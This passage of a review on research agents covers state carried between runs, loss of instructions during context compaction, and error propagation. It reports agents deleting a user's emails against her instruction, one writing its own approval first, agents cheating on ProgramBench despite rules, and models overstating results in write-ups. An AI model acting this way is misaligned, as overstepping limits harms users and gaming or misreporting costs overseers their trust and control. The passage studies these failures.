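The 31.82 points in the ablation are the combined effect of losing two functions of the shared files, so they don't isolate the effect of persistence. The files preserve information over time and let the specialists communicate, and Chen and colleagues describe them as both a store and a coordination channel. Without them, the coding specialist can't read the reading specialist's detailed notes, which would cause trouble even if the notes had just been written.

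A cleaner test would separate communication from persistence. One version could let specialists share full notes during a round of work and delete them at the end. Another could let each specialist keep its own notes from call to call while hiding everyone else's.

Systems that store state outside the context can start agents afresh, and a fresh start may itself help, because models tend to use a long, cluttered context less well. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a fresh start from that of stored state. Its system, Engram, runs a series of agents on the same problem. Each agent starts with an empty context, and before it finishes it adds its findings to a digest and saves its code, logs and results in an archive. Later agents can read both.

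The main test problem was to copy data between cloud data centres around the world as cheaply as possible within a time limit. The best human solution cost $626. Karimi and colleagues ran each version of the system ten times and averaged the lowest cost from each run.

| Version | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent with one long context | $902.60 |
| One agent that summarises its older context | $765.70 |
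| Series of agents, passing on only the best code | $700.30 |
| Series of agents, with the archive but no digest | $682.00 |
| Series of agents, with the digest but no archive | $667.30 |
| Series of agents, with both | $664.80 |

About $202 of the $238 improvement appears by the third row, before the agents pass on any written findings. They do pass on code, which is also state, so fresh starts may not account for all of the $202. But Karimi and colleagues also ran a version of an earlier system, Glia, that takes the best result from four agents that share nothing, and it averaged $705.80. That is close to the third row's $700.30, which suggests that passing on code contributed little and that most of the gain came from starting again with a clean context.

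The findings still cut the cost from $700.30 to $664.80, closing nearly half of the remaining gap to the human solution. Almost all of this reduction came from the digest, and the archive's extra $2.50 could easily be noise. If the same holds for AiScientist, some of its advantage over agents with one long history comes from the clean contexts that its files make possible. Carrying findings forward would still help, but less than a comparison with a single-context agent suggests.

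### Kosmos and its world model

AiScientist and Engram deal with engineering problems. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) at the company Edison Scientific developed Kosmos, which also searches the scientific literature and writes reports. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective. It then works in cycles of up to ten tasks, assigning some to agents that read papers and others to agents that analyse the data.

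In Kosmos, the agents share a structured store that Mitchener and colleagues call a world model. After each cycle, Kosmos adds summaries of what the agents found, then queries the store to choose the next cycle's tasks. When it determines that the objective is complete, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the notebook containing the analysis. A run takes up to 12 hours. On average, it involves 166 agent runs for data analysis and 36 for literature, which together read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code.

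One project shows how findings pass between the two kinds of agent. It aimed to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are especially vulnerable to ageing. An analysis of gene activity in mice identified the gene *Atp10a*, and a literature search connected it to flippases, enzymes that keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. The next analyses found that the gene became less active with age, as did nine related genes that might have compensated. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons expose these fats on their surface, which prompts the brain's immune cells to engulf the neurons. A second dataset, from another research group, showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

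A person with a search tool and a coding assistant could have followed this path, but would have had to read the analysis, think of searching for the gene, and carry the answer back to the data. Kosmos did this on its own, and its current version doesn't let scientists intervene between cycles.

#### How much work does a run replace?

Mitchener and colleagues estimate the labour in two ways. The first counts tasks. If an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to produce an analysis notebook, an average run equals about 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or roughly four months of full-time work. This assumes that the expert would have read all 1,500 papers, which seems unlikely. For the second, seven academic groups estimated how long they would have needed to reach the findings of a 20-cycle run, and their average was 6.14 months.

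The groups also rated the findings at cycles 5, 10 and 20. Mitchener and colleagues report that the number of valuable findings grew linearly with the number of cycles. This is encouraging, since an agent that lost track of its project would presumably start to repeat itself. But the later cycles were less productive than the early ones when measured by estimated months of human work, which only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20 while the number of cycles quadrupled.

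More cycles also mean more computing, more papers and more analyses, so the growth doesn't show what the world model contributed. Measuring that would require running Kosmos for 20 cycles with and without the world model. Kosmos's developers also ran the study themselves, their collaborators provided the ratings, and several of the scientists whose data Kosmos analysed are coauthors of the paper.

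#### Accuracy by type of statement

To check the reports, Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists whether 102 statements from three of the reports were correct. Without seeing the code or papers behind a statement, the experts had to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. Overall, they judged 79.4% of the statements correct. The paper also gives percentages for each type of statement, which readers can use to work out the number of statements and a rough margin of error.

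| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |

Synthesis statements interpret the data and the literature together. They are the most interesting type here because making them requires material from different stages, but they are also the rarest. There were only 19, so a different verdict on three would have raised their accuracy from 58% to 74%. The interval for synthesis overlaps with those of the other two types, and all three intervals are too narrow because they treat the statements as independent, when all 102 came from three reports.

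So the comparison is weak evidence that Kosmos is worse at synthesis, and weaker evidence of how much worse. There are other reasons to believe it is worse. Independent evaluators noticed that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims, and Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Good provenance doesn't prevent these problems. A reader can trace a claim to its notebook, find that the calculation is correct, and still disagree with Kosmos's interpretation.

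### ScienceFlow and returning to an earlier state

Researchers often realise that an earlier decision was wrong. An agent that carries only its latest state has to continue from that state or start over, while ScienceFlow can return to an earlier one.

It divides a long run into segments. Whenever the agent produces a result that the system can score, ScienceFlow saves a checkpoint:

$$s_v = (W_v, m_v, e_v, \ell_v)$$

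Each checkpoint contains a copy of the workspace $W_v$, the research notes $m_v$, the validation score $e_v$ and a record of the resources used, $\ell_v$. A segment ends when the context is nearly full or when the model answers in text without calling a tool. The agent then decides whether to start the next segment from the current state or from any saved checkpoint, and whether to continue the same line of work from there or try another.

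When ScienceFlow restores a checkpoint, it brings back the old files but keeps a summary of what the agent has tried since that checkpoint. Without the summary, the agent could easily repeat a failed approach. The time already used still counts against the budget.

In one 24-hour run, an agent had to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. It trained neural networks until new versions stopped improving. It then went back to an earlier checkpoint and used image features that the old networks had already extracted to train models based on decision trees. It went back again after a later attempt failed. Over the run, its validation error fell from 0.1100 to 0.0597. A summary of the early work could not have replaced the checkpoints, because the new models needed the saved features.

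ScienceFlow won medals in 70.22% of the 75 competitions in the full MLE-bench, 4.92 percentage points above the best earlier result that *ScienceFlow* cites. On the 22 competitions of the Lite version, it won medals in 80.30%, compared with 66.67% without the mechanism for choosing where to restart. That is a difference of three competitions, and most of the gap had opened within 12 hours.

The team also tested whether the agent's choices were good. They took seven decisions from one earlier run and replayed each one three times with each of the four combinations of starting point and direction, allowing four hours per attempt. The agent's original choice was the best of the four, or tied for best, in five of the seven cases. Choosing at random would have picked the single best option about twice. In one of the other two cases, near the end of the 24 hours, the agent carried on when returning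 to a strong earlier state would have done better. The test is small, since all seven decisions came from the same competition, but it is well designed because every alternative began from the same files and history. The comparison therefore tests the choice itself, which the ablation of AiScientist's shared files could not do.

Full copies of every saved workspace would have needed about 2,200 gigabytes for 33 tasks with measurements. ScienceFlow stores only the differences between consecutive checkpoints, which reduced the total to 189 gigabytes.

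MLE-bench and the iceberg task both provide an automatic score that the agent can use to identify its best earlier state. Much research, including the night-shift study, has no such score. An agent could save a checkpoint before each version of the study's analysis, but it would have to choose the best-justified version, and the size of the estimated sleep loss would be a terrible guide to that.

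### From the literature to a draft

The most complete run from hypothesis to manuscript among these systems comes from psychology. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) built a system of more than 50 agents that searches the literature, proposes a hypothesis, designs and preregisters a study, sets up recruitment, analyses the data and writes the paper. It produced three manuscripts on visual memory, mental rotation and mental imagery. On average, each took 17 hours of processing and cost $114, not counting payments to participants.

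People supplied the psychological tests, obtained ethical approval, launched the data collection, and chose between versions of some figures. All three studies used data from a single round of collection with 288 participants. The system had calculated that the second study needed 120 participants and the third needed 566.

The system keeps its sources in a store that grows as agents ask questions, and saves other work as files. When Wehr and colleagues removed the store, the output averaged six invented references, up from none, and its newest citation dated from 2019 on average instead of 2025. The effect is large but ambiguous in the same way as the AiScientist result, because removing the store takes away the agents' access to papers as well as their memory of what they read.

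Expert reviewers liked the writing, the literature coverage and most of the statistics. They also found overstated claims and a few inconsistencies that shared state might be expected to prevent. The second manuscript gave different numbers of participants in different sections. The third was confusing about a threshold that was 70% in the preregistration and 65% in the analysis. The system's files contained the right numbers, but an agent failed to use them at some stage before the draft. Most of the research team works for Explore Science, which owns the system.

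The systems therefore cover quite different parts of a project:

| System | Starts with | Ends with | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiScientist | A paper or task specification | Working code and results | Machine-learning engineering |
| Engram | An optimisation problem | An algorithm | Computer systems |
| ScienceFlow | A task with an automatic score | The best-scoring solution | Machine learning, optimisation and scientific modelling |
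| OpenAI4S | A defined computational task | Code, results and a report | Chemistry, biology and materials science |
| Kosmos | A dataset and an objective | Reports with cited statements | Mostly biology, some materials science |
| Wehr and colleagues' system | A set of psychological tests | A complete manuscript | Psychology |

Only the last one goes from a literature search and a new study design to a finished draft. Kosmos comes close, but it starts after someone else has designed the study and collected the data. The best measurements of how much carried state helps come from AiScientist, Engram and ScienceFlow, none of which has to turn a literature review into a paper. The 31.82 points are not an estimate of the effect in sociology or in the night-shift study. The effect there might be smaller, because an analysis takes fewer rounds than a Kaggle competition, or larger, because so much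 depends on decisions that aren't recorded in the code.

### What carrying state has not made possible

An agent that can keep track of a project for many hours won't necessarily have a good idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an October 2026 test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

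The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They already knew about that method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether agents can invent one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a whole project. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, and asked those researchers to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, and saw the same kinds of failure. According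 to MINT Research, they had also recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the outcome afterward.

Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a problem may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, the pattern fits the Epoch AI test. In both studies, the agents could write and run the code for a long series of experiments, but fell short in deciding what was worth trying or what the results meant. Neither study varied how the agents carried state, so better memory might have helped somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have supplied the missing 85% of a training method's gain.

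Newer models do better but still fall short. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects, by the standards they apply to their colleagues. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In an earlier, smaller trial, one Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over his own job to AI, and it failed every task.

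## What is lost when an agent's context is compacted?

An agent's memory often develops gaps when the harness compacts its context, and these gaps can lead the agent to do something its user has forbidden. Some loss is unavoidable, since a complete copy of the history would save no space. For a research project, it matters which information is lost and whether the agent can recover it.

### How compaction works

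The harness first compares the length of the history with a limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition that triggers compaction as

$$\ell(H^t) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$$

Here $H^t$ is the history up to turn *t*, $\ell$ is its length in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the size of the context window, and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer chooses. Harnesses usually set $\alpha$ at 90% to 95%, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). With a window of 200,000 tokens and $\alpha$ at 90%, compaction starts at 180,000 tokens.

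When an agent's context window fills up, a compactor, usually the same model that does the task, writes a summary of the history. The harness replaces the history with the summary and prompts the agent to continue. When the window fills up again, the compactor summarizes everything in it, including the earlier summary. Information missing from the first summary can't appear in the second unless the agent has come across it again.

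In tests on histories of about 100,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues found that the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. Summary length hardly depended on the length of the history. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote 672 tokens about histories of 10,000 tokens and 857 tokens about histories ten times as long.

Harnesses differ in what they exempt from compaction. Some keep the user's first message or the last few turns word for word. The one that Salle and colleagues used keeps only the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A rule in the user's first message therefore survives intact in some harnesses, but in others it survives only if the summary includes it.

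### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research on alignment and safety at Meta, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it started deleting her emails at high speed (Fortune, 2026). The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue said the agent lost the instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*.

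Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and asked it to review them all and suggest deletions, but not delete anything. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, before the agent could finish. A scripted user then sent messages such as "continue", but never approved a deletion. The researchers produced 20 compacted histories and continued each with five different phrases, for a total of 100 sessions.

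The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

The 100 sessions share 20 histories, so the zero before compaction comes from only 20 independent runs. The comparison between 30 and 13 is more informative because both sets of sessions began with the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in the reminder. This comparison shows that the missing rule caused many of the deletions. The counts also imply that the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the rule and in 2 of the 25 whose summary contained it.

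The reminder still failed in 13 sessions. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn. A summary can also change the goal. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the compactor described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

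### Scores that barely move

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer tasks. They used the same harness throughout, a coding program called OpenCode, and varied only when and how it compacted the context. The tasks came from three benchmarks. The first was PaperBench, the replication benchmark in the AiScientist study, from which they took three of the 20 papers. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model.

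In one set of tests, compaction was triggered at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, GPT-5.4 compacted twice per run and GPT-5.3-Codex less than once. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, barely changed across thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a window of the same size, but it compacted too rarely for its results to show much about the effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, did worse at the lowest threshold, where it scored 0.38 on PaperBench, compared with about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward.

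The researchers also compared five ways of compacting:

- **Self-summarization**, the default, in which the working model writes the summary.
- **Tool-output pruning**, which also replaces old search results and program output with a placeholder.
- **Filesystem offloading**, which saves the full history to a file and tells the agent where to find it.
- **Reasoning removal**, which deletes the model's older reasoning before it writes the summary.
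- **Small-model summarization**, in which the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary.

None of the alternatives beat the default. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did summaries by the smaller model, but neither change hurt Claude Opus 4.6. The saved history makes every loss recoverable in principle, but it helped no model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely reason is that an agent has to notice something is missing before it will search for it.

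The study ran each task only twice per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support any conclusion. The two newer models' scores probably stayed flat because their goal never changed and their work was on disk, so they could reread their files after each compaction. Salle and colleagues call benchmarks with these features "compaction-friendly".

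### Rules that disappear

The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. These rules appear only in the first message. OpenCode's summary instructions call for constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, and 1.93 were missing by the tenth compaction.

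Models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 probably comes from the changing mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often than the GPT models, so the later averages come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. About 36% of the rules remained after ten compactions. Fewer than 3% would have remained if every summary had independently lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, which suggests that compactors tend to copy rules that are already in the previous summary.

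Salle and colleagues studied what happens when people steer an agent as it works, using 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations with coding agents. They used a model to find 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. Overall, 19% were missing. The loss was 6.2% for feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% for process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% for scope exclusions, which put something off limits. A second model judged 24.5% of the constraints missing from the same summaries, with the same contrast between kinds of instruction.

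Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a rule about how to do the task. In the night-shift study, the instruction not to open the held-out file is a scope exclusion.

### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

An agent may break a rule that is still in its context, or forget one that it never has occasion to break. Salle and colleagues conclude in their main text that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, and that lost rules therefore can't explain how it started. Their detailed counts support this for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with violations, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps.

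For the GPT models, the order was reversed. In only 1 of their 21 runs with violations did the agent break a rule before the first compaction, and in 15 it first broke a rule after a summary that left that rule out. But these models' summaries left out most of the rules most of the time, so a violation would often follow such a summary by coincidence.

The researchers therefore looked at every rule in every interval between compactions, using only runs with no violations before the first compaction. Agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a retained rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). All 26 violations were of the internet rule, which agents broke in 1.8% of cases when it was missing and 0.9% when it was retained. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of the 24 missing constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of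 137 retained ones (19%), which is also inconclusive.

The inbox experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect, because deletions fell when the researchers restored the rule. The two results are compatible, since the forbidden act was the obvious next step in the inbox, whereas an agent rebuilding a program can do most of its work without going online. Losing a rule is probably most dangerous when the task gives the agent a reason to break it. The held-out file is such a case, because 200 more records would make the estimate of lost sleep more precise.

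### What helps an instruction survive

In a larger test of retention, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as citing primary sources rather than secondary ones or never opening a confidential folder, and inserted each into 50 long histories of three kinds: chat, tool use and long-horizon research. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. A person checked 50 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints.

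The research histories are the closest to a literature review. Each contains one message from a user, followed by hundreds of turns in which an agent searches, opens pages and reads. Retention there depended heavily on the compactor and its instructions:

| Compactor | Instructions for the summary | Length of history in tokens | Constraints kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | None | 100,000 | 0% |
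| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 100,000 | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi's | 100,000 | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 220,000 | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi's | 220,000 | 98.0% |

Under Anthropic's instructions, the summary should include anything that would help the agent continue. The instructions from Pi, which OpenClaw uses, set a fixed layout with a heading for constraints and preferences. That heading may explain why GPT-5.4-mini went from 26% with Anthropic's instructions to 98% with Pi's. But in the chat histories, which move between topics, the same model kept 28.3% of the constraints with Anthropic's instructions and only 6.7% with Pi's. So a template that works well for one kind of work may fail in another.

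Retention also depends on a constraint's position and the length of the history. With Pi's instructions, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the start of a tool-use history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. In histories of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. Marking a constraint as important helped less, raising retention with Anthropic's instructions from 9.1% to 22.0%.

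To find out whether retention affects behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave a model two possible actions, one of which followed the rule. They measured how often it chose that action under different conditions and combined the results into a score:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{c_{\text{comp}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{ub}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Effective retention (ER) compares three compliance rates: $c_{\text{comp}}$ after compaction, $c_{\text{none}}$ with a history that never contained the rule, and $c_{\text{ub}}$ when the rule comes directly after the summary. When gpt-oss-120b compacted research histories with Pi's instructions, these rates were 56.2%, 49.1% and 96.1%, respectively. ER was therefore about 15%, meaning that most of the rule's effect was lost.

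The model followed the rule only 70.7% of the time when its context still held the complete history, including the rule. A bigger context window would postpone compaction but would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a rule 100,000 tokens back has less influence than one the model has just read.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two averages cover different kinds of instructions. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which seldom disappear. Wang and colleagues tested only side constraints, not feature requirements. The most similar constraints in SWE-chat are process instructions and scope exclusions, about 64% of which survived.

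The compactors also differed. The 17% is an average over every combination of compactor and scenario, including two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost nearly every constraint. Without them, the average is about 23%. Most of the remaining compactors were fairly small open-weight models, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code.

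Wang and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose. They stated each constraint once, at the start of a history that usually had nothing to do with it. Real users give instructions throughout a session, about the work they are doing, and the agent may repeat them. Wang and colleagues also scored more strictly than Salle and colleagues. They required the rule to be present as an instruction, while Salle and colleagues also counted a rule that the summary clearly implied.

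Artificial placement can't fully explain the losses, though. Wang and colleagues also tested compactors on 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, paired with the records of agents resolving those issues, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Neither figure is a general rate of forgetting. For rules about how to work, the losses of about 36% in SWE-chat and 31% in the first ProgramBench summaries are probably more relevant to current research agents. Both numbers come from coding, and a project that lasts for weeks will go through many compactions.

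### What the night-shift agent can recover

Suppose the agent in the night-shift study reaches its context limit while exploring the 400 available records. Its cleaned data and scripts are on disk, and it can reopen Paper A for the effect size.

The instruction about the held-out file may exist only in the conversation. If a summary lists the project's files but omits that instruction, the held-out file would look like ordinary data.

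The agent can partly recover the reason for rejecting Paper B. The analysis script shows that the study measures sleep over 24 hours, but not that the researcher rejected a paper for failing to do so. If a later search finds Paper B again, the agent would have to repeat the comparison of sleep measures, and might not realise that it needed to.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can finish a task from different models' summaries of its earlier work. They collected 200 tasks in web search, coding and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of twelve models reduce the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had needed.

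The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best compactor, Claude Opus 5. Some of the failures were due to the limit on actions, since an agent that found a slower but valid route could run out of steps.

When compaction came late in a run rather than early, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% in search but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% in coding. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where progress is stored. A half-repaired program is on disk, while evidence from a search is mostly in the context. Late in a coding task, the agent succeeded 71.9% of the time with only the files and no summary. If research agents behave the same way, compaction will do more damage late in a literature review than late in an analysis, unless the agent has been writing its findings to files.

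Agents were more likely to repeat finished work when their summary omitted something critical. Other summaries presented tentative evidence as settled conclusions, and this error was more common when the agent stopped too early with a wrong result.

### Keeping the rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store rules separately, so that no compactor can leave them out. Wang and colleagues built an extractor for this purpose. After each message from the user, a small model decides whether the message contains a lasting constraint and, if so, adds it to a list. At compaction, the harness attaches the list to the summary:

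$$\hat{H}_E^t = C(H^t) \oplus S^t$$

Here $C(H^t)$ is the compactor's summary, $S^t$ is the list of constraints, and $\oplus$ is concatenation. The extractor kept 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints in the three scenarios, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Extraction took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Simply telling the compactor to preserve every constraint was much less effective, and in the chat histories it kept less than 40% of them.

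The extractor would probably catch the instruction about the held-out file. But as Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor adds constraints and never removes any, and the researcher's rule expires once the analysis plan is final. The list has to include that condition, or the agent may refuse to open the file even after the plan is final. The extractor also looks for new constraints only in the user's messages, so it would miss the reason for rejecting Paper B if that reason appeared in the agent's own notes. It would probably miss the reason even if the researcher had typed it, because it ignores background facts. Reasons like this need to be recorded in a decision log on disk.

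An agent can also disobey a list of rules, as happened in the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder. The harness's permissions are still the safer protection for the held-out file.

### Better timing and training

Compacting at a fixed threshold can interrupt an agent halfway through an argument. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, let the model choose when to compact. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to decide whether to compact, using a short list of criteria. It should compact after finishing a subtask, but not in the middle of a derivation or when it is stuck. On search tasks, this method improved accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points over no compaction and cost 30% to 70% less per question. It also matched or beat summaries at fixed intervals.

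In a literature review, a natural moment to compact would be after the agent has assessed a paper and written down its decision. Compacting then protects unfinished reasoning, but doesn't make the summary more likely to include a rule from the first week. Compacting earlier, while the history is shorter, should help with that, but it also means more compactions and so more chances to lose something.

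Another approach is to train models to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward both a model's actions and its summaries when it completed a task. With compaction switched on, their version of GLM-4.5-Air went from solving 59.8% to 66.4% of a sample of software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Training on the actions alone reached 64.5%. The summaries also became longer and more detailed. The method is now used in training a larger model, GLM-5.2.

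The reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task. If the agent can finish sooner by ignoring a rule, and the test doesn't check whether it followed the rule, training gives it no reason to keep the rule in its summaries.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, added a goal that is better suited to this problem. They trained the model to behave after compaction as it would have done with the full history. For each token that the model writes after compaction, they compare two probability distributions:

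$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_t$ is the compacted context and $h_t$ is the original. The value is zero when both contexts lead to the same predictions, and grows as the predictions diverge. A small model trained with this extra signal reached 62.8% accuracy on a search benchmark and 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% and 46.8% when trained on task success alone.

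In principle, this method can teach a model to keep a prohibition. If the model is unlikely to open the held-out file when given the full history, but not when given the summary, the two distributions differ, and training will reduce the difference. However, the method can only teach the model to follow rules as well as it does with the full history. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, rule-following with the full history was far from perfect.

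*RECAP*, *CompAct-Bench* and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* don't measure whether rules survive compaction. In all three, the harness keeps the original task prompt word for word, so rules in that prompt were never at risk. Keeping the prompt is an easy and sensible precaution for any research agent, but it doesn't protect instructions that the researcher adds later, which may be most of the instructions in a project of several weeks.

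### Checking a summary before using it

Once a summary has replaced the history, the agent's later steps can't reveal what is missing, because they all depend on the summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the agent continue with its full history while the compactor works. A second model then compares the summary with the steps the agent took while the compactor worked. If those steps relied on a fact or plan that the summary lacks or distorts, the system corrects the summary before using it. This improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and saved time, since the agent no longer had to wait for the summary.

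In one example, a user wanted an agent to remove a function from one file and leave it in another. The compactor changed this instruction to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. With the full history, the agent was about to leave the second file alone and start testing, so the steps it took with that history would have exposed the mistake.

The check covers only a few steps, averaging about two in search tasks and four in coding. That was enough to catch most of the errors in their tests, because the errors usually showed up within three steps. But a prohibition can take much longer to affect what the agent does. If the agent spends those steps cleaning the 400 exploratory records, nothing it does will depend on the rule about the held-out file, so a summary that omits the rule can pass the check.

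## How does a mistake in one stage affect the later ones?

Error propagation occurs when a mistake in one stage changes the work of later stages. An agent that keeps everything it needs can still go wrong if some of what it keeps is false. For example, if the literature review produces a wrong number and the harness carries it into the design, the analysis and the draft, all three will build on it. People often use a simple calculation to show how serious this is, but it describes real projects poorly.

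### Ten steps at 95% accuracy

If every step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *t* of them succeed is $p^t$. For ten steps at 95% accuracy, this gives

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length of task, *H*, at which the chance of a perfect run falls to *s*:

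$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of a run with no mistakes falls to one half after about 14 steps. At 99%, it takes 69 steps, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. These figures assume that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that nobody corrects a mistake.

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, give the 60% figure for their ten-stage system for systematic reviews. It uses Claude to screen papers, extract their data and write the manuscript, and the statistics program R for the analysis. They think the figure substantially overstates the problem, for three reasons. People make decisions at five points and can correct errors there. Many errors don't compound, since a study that the screening wrongly excludes is just absent. And the statistical stages run ordinary code, so they add no language-model errors.

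These reasons aren't equally strong. Statistical analysis is only one of the ten stages, so making it perfect raises the chance that every stage is correct only from 60% to 63%, and correct code will still process wrong input. A missing study is harmless only if it resembles the ones that remain. If the screening mostly drops studies that found no effect, the pooled estimate will be too high and the manuscript will report it. The case therefore depends mostly on human correction, and Lin and Yeh don't yet have validation data showing how many errors people catch.

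The independence assumption can also make the calculation too optimistic. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking handoffs between agents, points out that later agents reuse what earlier ones produced, so an early defect can grow. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, although a misspelled author name does much less damage than a wrong effect size.

### An effect size copied wrongly

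Suppose Paper A in the night-shift study had reported a loss of 15 minutes of sleep instead of 30. With the same standard deviation of 75 minutes, the effect size would be 0.2. But the agent reads the wrong row of a table and records 0.4.

This mistake is realistic, since Lin and Yeh name reading from the wrong table as a known failure of their extraction stage. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects measurements of electro-optic materials from published papers. Even after much improvement, about half of its values differed from a hand-read reference in at least one field. Not all of these were wrong numbers, since the mismatch could be in a label or a temperature. In an early version, one record labeled a coefficient as a different physical property.

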